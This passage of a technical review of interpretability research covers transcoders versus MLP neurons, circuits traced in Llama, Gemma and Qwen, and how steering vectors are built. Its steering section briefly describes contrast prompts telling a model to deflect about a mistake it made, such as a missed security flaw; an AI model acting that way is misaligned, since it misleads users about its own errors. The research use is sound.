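The first share grows because larger models have more neurons per layer while the transcoders stay the same size. For all but one transcoder, neuron features made up at least 40 per cent of the attribution-graph nodes in the last third of the layers.

Neuron features also seem to account for most of the MLP computation that transcoders capture. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of each transcoder, which records how much each output changes with each input, with that of the real MLP. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for the remaining features. Another group had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Ablating the matching neuron features' contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

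Evidence from retraining transcoders is more mixed. If a feature stands for something in the model, it should reappear when the transcoder is trained from a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active per token. At a width of a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those were neuron features. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if each sign counts separately, so the extra width found few new stable features.

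But the result was different for transcoders with the JumpReLU function, the kind in Gemma Scope 2. At a width of 262,000, about 67,000 features reappeared in a second training run, and only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 features therefore reappeared without matching any single neuron. The researchers have no explanation for this result, which weakens their broader claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP.

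The problem may be worse in cross-layer transcoders. In two public ones, the features that relied most on writing to later layers tended to be the least like neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this result preliminary, but it fits the toy experiments in which such features skipped intermediate steps.

### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

These two papers do not explain why neurons had looked so bad. In October 2026, the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. Cammarata had helped produce some of that evidence while at OpenAI.

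Much of the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. One of its neurons responded to both cats and cars, which researchers took as a sign that the network combines concepts when it has too few neurons to represent them separately. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In another well-known case, the network seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata looked again and found no later neurons that used this combination.

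Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with standard architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger model had several for particular kinds of car. Superposition instead predicts that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated concepts.

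Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and comes to detect related ones. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

The numbers for language models are rougher. In 2023 Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model on a scale of 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for a rater to ignore it. Cammarata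 presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against reading the percentages too precisely.

Goodfire published more systematic measurements in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

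Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents also ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A judge model that saw only a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is easy because random text rarely activates a neuron for, say, Colorado. In a harder test, the judge simulated a neuron by predicting its activations token by token. These predictions made up for 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron, though only where the neuron was strongly active.

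Shone and Dunlap, two Anthropic researchers, reached similar conclusions by looking at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron activates on unrelated inputs, a password cracker and a Gospel writer, but adds "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which should make it easier to relate neurons in different layers.

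Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis would predict, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons as detectors and steering vectors.

Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary. In Llama 3.1 8B, nearly half a million neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons too would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If this is right, researchers could read the MLPs neuron by neuron but might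 still need SAEs or something similar for the residual stream.

### Objections to the neuron view

Early reactions to Cammarata's essay were divided. The news report quotes enthusiasts, but also Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considered it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a top model's internals. Hilton's point would hold even if every neuron had a clear label, because the labels would not explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata agrees that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

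These reactions came before Goodfire's measurements. The most detailed reply to those is inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It allowed each model the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons had to stay active. The necessary share fell as models grew, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number per token still rose:

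| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent also left out the shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule. Expert neurons may also look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This check has not yet been run on the model that Goodfire studied.

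A circuit can need only 200 neurons when a model needs hundreds of thousands because the two figures come from different tests. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make the model choose "are" over "is", and they held all the others at their average activation, which keeps whatever those neurons contribute on a typical prompt. In the loss tests, the discarded neurons were set to zero, and the rest had to support every prediction in ordinary text. A small circuit for one choice is therefore compatible with the model using a very large number of neurons on each token.

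The choice of text matters too, because a description that fits a neuron on common text may fail in situations unlike the training data. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that the field set out to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in such situations. Tigges and colleagues themselves describe a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes, which a small sample of prompts could easily miss.

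### Training models with sparse weights

A third approach is to train a model whose neurons are easy to trace. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The researchers then removed everything the model did not need for a given task. On simple, hand-written tasks, this often left small circuits whose neurons represented natural concepts and had connections a person could follow.

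This approach doesn't require transcoders or the assumption that ordinary neurons are readable. At a given size, though, sparser models are easier to understand but perform worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Drori's evidence that the extracted circuits may not match the model's true computations also applies here.

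Studying a sparse model trained from scratch also doesn't directly explain Gemma or Llama. The OpenAI researchers had only preliminary results on using their method to explain an existing dense model. But Arora and colleagues suggest that mainstream models may be getting sparser. Gated MLPs may let a layer hold more concepts without activating more neurons, and a mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its neurons unused on any one token. If so, neurons could be better units of analysis for today's models than they were for GPT-2.

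### Which replacement is better

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers score a replacement for the MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B, and the result was poor, as in the 2025 test. The reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average output, and the model's predictions changed a lot. They then trained one linear map per layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. The corrected neurons reproduced the original model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, but were still much worse at reconstructing its internal activations. The same pattern appeared in other models.

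Further corrections improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison is not quite even, because the linear maps were trained partly to match the output probabilities, whereas transcoders are typically trained only on reconstruction. The Gemma Scope transcoders still had an advantage for attribution graphs. With 10 to 100 active units per token, they traced a larger share of the influence on the output back to the prompt than neurons did.

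The answer also depends on the layer. Neuron features are rare in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B and become common about halfway through. To see what transcoders add early on, the researchers searched the first six layers for the single unit that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors". The text that most strongly activated that unit contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases when the units were transcoder features, and in none when they were neurons.

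The gap was smaller in Qwen 3 4B, at 21.7 per cent for transcoder features against 0.6 per cent for neurons. It also depended heavily on how the transcoder was trained, since a plain transcoder for the same model reached only 2.6 per cent. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, neurons reached 20.1 per cent. On 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used a few neurons did at least as well as those that used transcoder features. Such scores are weak evidence that a neuron represents the concept, because similar classifiers could detect the two-word phrases almost perfectly from neurons even though no neuron stood for any of the phrases.

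Weak activations are the other point of dispute. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed Claude Haiku 4.5 ten excerpts for each of two units and asked which unit a further excerpt belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. This difference may explain why earlier studies rated learned features as more interpretable.

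Tigges and colleagues defend the focus on strong activations because they found that neurons have most of their effect in the top and bottom 3 per cent of their range. That makes neurons a reasonable first choice for tracing the later layers of a recent model, especially one without public transcoders. But strong activations can be ambiguous too. When Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and none dedicated to the colour. The transcoder features in that layer each combined two to four neurons, and some of these features represented only red.

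## What circuit tracing has found in open-weight models

Many of the best-known circuits come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced a wide range of behaviours in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Outside researchers cannot rerun those experiments, but they can look for the same circuits in the open-weight models Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Some circuits look much the same in these models, while others are weaker or work differently.

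Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples from these successes. The examples show that the model uses a mechanism on certain prompts, but not how often it relies on that mechanism. Most studies of open-weight models have the same limitation.

### Two-step recall

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", which it could have memorised or worked out by first identifying the state as Texas. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. Both paths lead to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku identifies the state and then its capital, although a shortcut operates alongside these two steps.

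The researchers labelled and grouped the features before running any interventions. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku continue with something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This test is the most convincing because the circuit predicted a specific new answer. Swapping in places that were not US states sometimes took a stronger intervention.

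Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in Llama 3.1 8B, using MLP neurons as units and 50 questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question, they kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of the combined logits of the five likeliest next tokens. After excluding 12 neurons that are always active, they had 257, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that match those in Haiku: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three). Some of the matches are loose. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is "words ending in 'un'".

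The researchers steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. The model may not need the "state" neurons to answer, or the six the researchers picked may not be the important ones. The diagram of six groups leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, so it is far from a full account of how the model gets to "Austin".

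Arora and colleagues also tested the most important "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions. The neuron is in layer 23, and its description mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals. By multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2, they could switch the top answer on most questions from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore has a consistent role, at least for questions in this form.

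Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuit for such questions in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, looks similar to Haiku's. In the same model, Birardi and Paulo's automated swaps worked for nearly three quarters of the pairs of US states but fewer than a fifth of the pairs of painters. So even if a model has a clear circuit for state capitals, it may not answer other two-step questions the same way.

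### Addition

Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku solves 36 + 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5. If the estimate is in the low nineties, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95.

Arora and colleagues searched for the same ingredients in Llama 3.1 8B, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit, they measured how well a neuron's attribution score separated sums ending in that digit from the rest. On this measure, 0.5 is chance, and values near 0 or 1 mean the neuron is highly informative. For every digit, at least one neuron scored below 0.1 or above 0.9.

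As a check, they looked for neurons that track the remainder when the sum is divided by a number from 2 to 9. They found clear examples only for 2 and 5, which divide 10. If the method tended to find patterns by chance, it should have found some for 3 or 7 too. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may track the approximate size of the sum instead.

The automatic descriptions did not mention the neurons' role in arithmetic. The description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 is about years in discussions of US presidents, so a search for "addition" would not have found it.

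In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) worked out how Llama 3.1 8B adds. They searched for small sets of directions in the residual stream that they could patch from one prompt to another with predictable results, rather than using attribution graphs. They studied ordinary sums as well as questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month is six months after August. For that question, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could have counted six steps around it. When the researchers patched the result of a month question into an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time, and it never answered with a month.

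The addition happens largely in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons. Their activity rises and falls regularly as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For the sum of $a$ and $b$, the neurons with period $T$ together write a point on a circle:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}\right)$$

With a period of 10, the sum 95 lands on the same point as 5, 15 and 85, so the circle represents only the last digit. Consecutive sums are 36 degrees apart and easy to distinguish. With a period of 100, each sum from 0 to 99 has its own point, but consecutive sums are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94. The long periods give the rough size of the sum, and the short ones make it precise. The two paths in Haiku achieve something similar, although Llama combines more than two pieces of information.

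Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86 per cent. The errors in the second case were mostly on sums of two large numbers, so the researchers have probably missed some neurons with long periods. Removing just the two neurons with period 2, which track whether the sum is odd or even, moved probability to neighbouring wrong answers.

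Directions learned from ordinary sums could also steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, but only when the researchers made them ten times as strong as normal. Later layers may therefore also use other information.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives a different account. In Llama 3 8B, it attributes almost two thirds of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers to a single digit position each, such as the ones or the tens. The two accounts may be compatible, because a neuron with a period of 10 would also look specific to the ones digit.

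### Planning

Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before it writes the line, rather than choosing the word only when it reaches the end. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them there and adding a feature for "green" strongly affected which word ended the line, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

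Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They call something planning only if a representation of a future word meets two conditions:

1. It causes the model to produce that word later (forward planning).
2. It causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning).

For example, a model may already represent "Austin" when it has processed only "The capital of Texas". If removing this representation stops the model from outputting "Austin" later, the representation meets the first condition. It probably doesn't meet the second, because the model would output "is" next whatever the capital was. Showing that a probe can predict a future word from the activations is also not enough to meet these conditions.

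In the simplest task, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose "an" if it is going to say "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models did better, but only the 14B model correctly chose "an" more than 80 per cent of the time. The smaller models' errors do not seem to come from failing to work out the word after the article, because in a similar task with "is" and "are", they could calculate the right number but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

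In the 14B model's graph, features for "accountant" activate "say a/an" features, which lead to "an". The researchers tested such features in all five models:

- On prompts that a model got right, setting the planning features to zero lowered the probability of "an".
- On prompts it got wrong, multiplying them by five raised that probability, including in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random features did not help.
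- Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which is the more common article and may be the model's default.

Alternatively, the "accountant" direction may happen to overlap with the direction for "an" and raise the score of "an" without any planning. When the researchers froze all the other features, so that only this direct effect remained, the interventions had much less effect. Most of the effect therefore runs through intermediate features. But in a separate test, steering with the planning features often made models output the planned word and seldom made them output "a" or "an". A third task, on the Spanish articles "el" and "la", was also less successful. In that task, the planning features represented the English noun, which has no grammatical gender.

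To study poetry, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen 3 32B write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, so that the models couldn't rely on memorised poems. The 14B model completed about 60 per cent of them with a perfect rhyme. The researchers then traced up to 100 successful couplets per model. In the larger models, "near end of line" features become active towards the end of the second line. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy its rhyming sound. Unlike Haiku's "rabbit" features, this circuit doesn't select a word before the line begins.

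To test for forward planning, the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases, a substantial share given how often they rhyme normally. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the lines written under this intervention and the original lines, then had the models complete them while steering towards the new rhyme. The models were no more likely to produce that rhyme when completing the lines written under the intervention, so the earlier words in those lines had apparently not led up to it.

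The 14B model did sometimes plan a short phrase. For example, a "say 'night'" feature could be active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers used such features to steer the models' continuations of short stories, larger models more often adjusted the preceding words to fit the planned word. But few outputs were coherent while also containing that word and leading up to it.

As Qwen 3 models get larger, forward planning therefore improves before backward planning does, and even the 14B model rarely plans several tokens ahead. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models acquire it only after easier ways to improve their predictions. The contrast with Haiku fits this explanation, but the two studies used different transcoders and tests. The automatic rule for finding Qwen's rhyme features also missed many of them, which could have weakened the interventions.

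### Circuits shared between languages

A multilingual model could use separate circuits for each language or the same circuits for all of them. Lindsey and colleagues studied this in Haiku by asking it for the opposites of words. Arora and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with six words in nine languages (54 prompts). They found neurons for the language of the prompt, for the word's meaning in any language (such as "hot") and for the quality it describes (such as temperature). The meaning neurons were in the early and middle layers. The language neurons were throughout the model but were most common in the final layers.

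They found no neuron for "opposite" that was important across the prompts, and none that controlled the output language by itself. The language neurons need a better test, because with only six similar prompts per language, a neuron that responds to one Italian word in the question would look like a neuron for Italian.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, wanted to know how the training data affects this sharing. They trained small models of their own on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent. They also trained cross-layer transcoders and gave each feature a multilingual score:

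$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

Here $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active text samples in language $l$. A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language and 1 if it is equally common in all five. An even split between two languages gives about 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. This held for every mixture of languages, and Llama 3.2 1B showed a similar pattern. In the 4-layer models, all layers had similar scores, so this kind of sharing may require a minimum depth. Harrasse and colleagues could also replace one output language with another by changing a small set of frequently active features in the final layers.

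The same pattern appeared in a model that Harrasse and colleagues trained on only the other four languages, so shared features can form without any English. Earlier studies had suggested instead that models translate internally into English. Qwen's use of features for English nouns in a Spanish task suggests that English still has a special role in models trained mostly on it.

Circuits for words like "the" were mostly specific to one language. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small pieces, which the first few layers had to put back together.

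### Images and text

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended the method to images. They studied Gemma 3 4B, which converts each image into 256 tokens and processes them together with the text. They trained per-layer transcoders on both images and text.

Features on image tokens are hard to label because image tokens, unlike words, mean nothing to a human reader. To label them, the researchers used heat maps of where the image encoder attends and small sets of related pictures. In the graph for a sea otter photo, running the features on 30 more sea otter pictures made them much easier to interpret.

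Features that combine how something looks with what it means appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. Yang and colleagues describe several circuits:

- **Arithmetic in a picture.** When the image showed "1 + 2", features for the appearance of the numeral "3" became active in the middle layers. The model may therefore do part of the calculation in visual terms. Other features represented ranges of numbers and remainders, as in the text-only circuits.
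- **Planets.** For "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars, the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth. Later features and the model's answer changed to match Earth. The Mars picture also activated "space shuttle" features, although the prompt did not mention space travel.
- **A hand with six fingers.** The model miscounted the fingers. Strong features for hands activated the circuit for "five", while features for the numeral "6" were no stronger than those for unrelated numbers.

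These findings are less secure than those for text. The interventions changed the replacement model, not the original Gemma model, so they cannot show that Gemma responds in the same way. The researchers found the circuits by hand and judged the effects by inspection. The heat maps sometimes missed the relevant part of the image. In the arithmetic example, it was hard to tell whether a feature helped compute the answer or only represented it.

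### Memory in agents

Some chat assistants store facts about a user and retrieve them in later conversations. Mao and colleagues traced how Qwen 3 models handle the three steps of such a system. The model first extracts facts from a conversation, then decides whether to add, update, delete or keep facts in the store, and later answers questions from the facts that the system retrieves. Each step is a separate run with its own prompt.

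The researchers computed 200 graphs for each step and model. The table shows the gap between the effects of removing the ten most recurrent features and ten random ones on the probability of the model's answer, in percentage points:

| Model | Extracting facts | Deciding on changes | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.4 | 25.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.7 | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 22.4 | 17.2 | 14.2 |
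| Qwen 3 14B | 35.1 | 4.8 | 14.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 6 | 27 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29 | 41 | 33 |

In both families, the smallest model had a clear circuit for deciding on changes to its memory but little or none for the other two steps. A small model may therefore change its memory before it can reliably handle the facts in it. In one example, the 0.6B model overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while the 8B model left the fact unchanged.

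This order depends partly on the prompt. With a different memory system, which asks for keywords and tags instead of sentences, the 0.6B model also had a measurable circuit for extraction. The smaller effects above 4B do not necessarily mean weaker circuits, because the larger models seem to spread extraction over more features. Removing more than ten features increased the effect on extraction in those models but changed it little in the 4B model.

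In models with 4B or more parameters, extraction and answering share a cluster of features in the last layers. Mao and colleagues think the model uses this cluster whenever it relies on information in its prompt, not only for memory. They copied the cluster's activations between unrelated question-answering prompts in the 8B model, and 110 of 200 answers changed. None changed to the answer from the other prompt, so the cluster doesn't simply store the answer.

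Strengthening the features for extraction and answering did not reliably improve the system. In the 8B model, it raised the share of facts recalled from 90.0 to at most 93.2 per cent. In the 4B model, multiplying the features by five cut recall from 83.8 to 21.8 per cent, yet multiplying them by ten raised it to 86.6. Mao and colleagues had more success using the circuits to find which step had gone wrong.

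### How widely the circuits hold

Two-step recall has the broadest support. Researchers have found similar steps in models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, using both transcoder features and neurons, so a flaw in one set of transcoders cannot explain the result. Last-digit features for addition also recur across models. But the detailed account of how neurons with different periods compute the sum comes from Llama 3.1 8B alone, and Feucht and colleagues caution against assuming it applies to other models. The open-weight evidence for planning covered here comes only from the Qwen 3 family, and the image circuits all come from Gemma 3 4B.

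The choice of prompts limits even the findings that hold across several models. Many of the tests vary one word in a fixed sentence, such as the city in a question about state capitals. Mao and colleagues traced only correct responses, and Hanna and Ameisen traced only couplets that rhymed. Circuits from these prompts help explain how a model succeeds, but the model may fail for reasons the graphs don't show.

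Nearly all the graphs also explain a single token, such as "Austin" or "an". A single token may not capture a hidden goal or the reason for a long answer. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction in activation space that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried something related on Gemma 3 27B, tracing which neurons a steering vector for distress affects. They found some related to distress and apology, but they had used Claude Haiku to filter the candidates for those meanings, so the match is little evidence of what else the vector does.

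## Steering vectors: how they are built and applied

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, usually to the residual stream, in order to change the output in a particular way. A researcher might add a direction for honesty, for instance, to make a model more likely to admit a mistake. In the simplest version, the activation vector $h$ becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

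where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. A negative strength pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Steering differs from three other ways of changing what a model does:

- Prompting changes the text that the model receives.
- Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training.
- Ablation removes something that the model has computed. Steering can add something that the model would not have computed on that prompt at all.

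According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and adds little computation while the model runs. Researchers can also combine it with prompting.

### Contrastive activation addition

The standard way to build a steering vector is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Nina Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2023 in experiments on Llama 2. It has four steps:

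1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the residual stream at one layer.
3. Average the vectors for each side and subtract: $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$.
4. In a new run, add $\alpha v$ at that layer, at some or all token positions.

The subtraction cancels anything the two sides have in common, such as the topic, but keeps any consistent difference, whether or not the researcher intended it. If all the honest answers were longer, the vector might also make the model's answers longer.

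Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, reduced this risk by keeping the two prompts in each pair almost identical. In each of 50 scenarios, both prompts described a mistake the model had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and included a user's question about it. The prompts differed only in the closing instruction, which was either to report truthfully or to deflect. The model generated both answers, and the researchers averaged its activations over each one.

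Each step can be done differently. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) used 256 pairs and recorded activations only at the last token of the prompt. Herbster and colleagues took their direction from a classifier that separates the two sets of activations, but this direction was almost the same as the difference of means. Braun compared seven types of prompt for building CAA vectors and found that the resulting vectors had distinct directions but performed similarly overall.

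### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions. The average activation is $(3, 1)$ on the honest texts and $(1, 1)$ on the dishonest ones, so the steering vector is $v = (2, 0)$. On a new prompt, the activation is $h = (1, 2)$. A later part of the model computes the score $w \cdot h$, where $w = (1, -1)$, and the model answers honestly if the score is positive.

| Strength | State | Score | Length of state |
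|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | −1 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | (2, 2) | 0 | 2.83 |
| 1 | (3, 2) | +1 | 3.61 |

At strength 0.5, the score is exactly on the boundary, and at strength 1 the answer becomes honest. The score rises linearly with strength because there is no nonlinear step between adding the vector and reading the score. In a real model, later layers process the steered state further, so doubling the strength may not double the effect.

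### Choosing the layer, positions and strength

Researchers have to choose a layer where the model already represents the behaviour but still has enough layers left to act on it. Herbster and colleagues tested layers throughout the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. Steering towards honesty worked best around layer 26 and steering towards compassion around layer 29, both about a third of the way through. Beyond layer 30, adding a large multiple of the compassion vector made the text much less coherent. Aparin and Gaintseva steered all seven of their models three quarters of the way through to keep the comparison fair, and note that their results might differ at other layers.

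The researcher also decides whether to steer the prompt tokens as well as the generated ones. Steering the prompt tokens changes how the model processes the request.

The effect of a given strength depends on the length of $v$. Herbster and colleagues scaled their vectors so that a strength of 1 moves a state by the average gap between the two sets of examples. They then tried many combinations of layer, position and strength, and had a language model score the answers for honesty or compassion and for coherence. They picked the combination with the highest honesty or compassion score that kept at least 90 per cent of normal coherence. Such searches are common, so published results often describe steering at its best setting.

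### Angle and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of a state. In the worked example, a strength of 1 reduces the angle between $h$ and $v$ from 63 to 34 degrees and makes $h$ 61 per cent longer. Some researchers think that a concept depends only on the angle and that extra length may harm the text. Their methods, angular and spherical steering, rotate the state towards $v$ while keeping its length. Rotating $h$ to 34 degrees at its original length gives about $(1.86, 1.24)$, which scores 0.62, compared with 1 when the vector is added.

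Aparin and Gaintseva tested this view on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes did almost as well when the researchers first rescaled every activation vector to the same length, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. Nearly all the information about these concepts is therefore in the vector's direction.

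But length still affected the quality of the text. To separate the two effects, the researchers set the steered state to

$$h' = \beta\,\|h\|\left(\gamma\, s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; n\right)$$

where $s$ is the steering direction and $n$ the direction of the rest of $h$, both with length 1. The number $\gamma$ sets the cosine of the angle to $s$, and $\beta$ multiplies the original length. With $\gamma$ at 0.7, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. The effect on the target behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

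A cosine of 0.7 is very strong steering, since about half of the state's squared length lies along a single direction. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for other information. This can only be part of the explanation, because these models rescale the vector before each block processes it, so the next block receives the same input at either length. Length still matters when that block's output is added to the stream, because the same addition changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's.

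In their other comparisons, however, restoring each state's original length after ordinary CAA hardly changed the results. Two methods that both preserved length also differed a lot in how much they damaged the text. Ordinary addition turns some tokens much further than others, and this uneven turning seems to matter as well as the length. Because $\alpha$ controls all of these effects together, it is hard to compare strengths between tokens, layers or models.

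### Other sources of vectors

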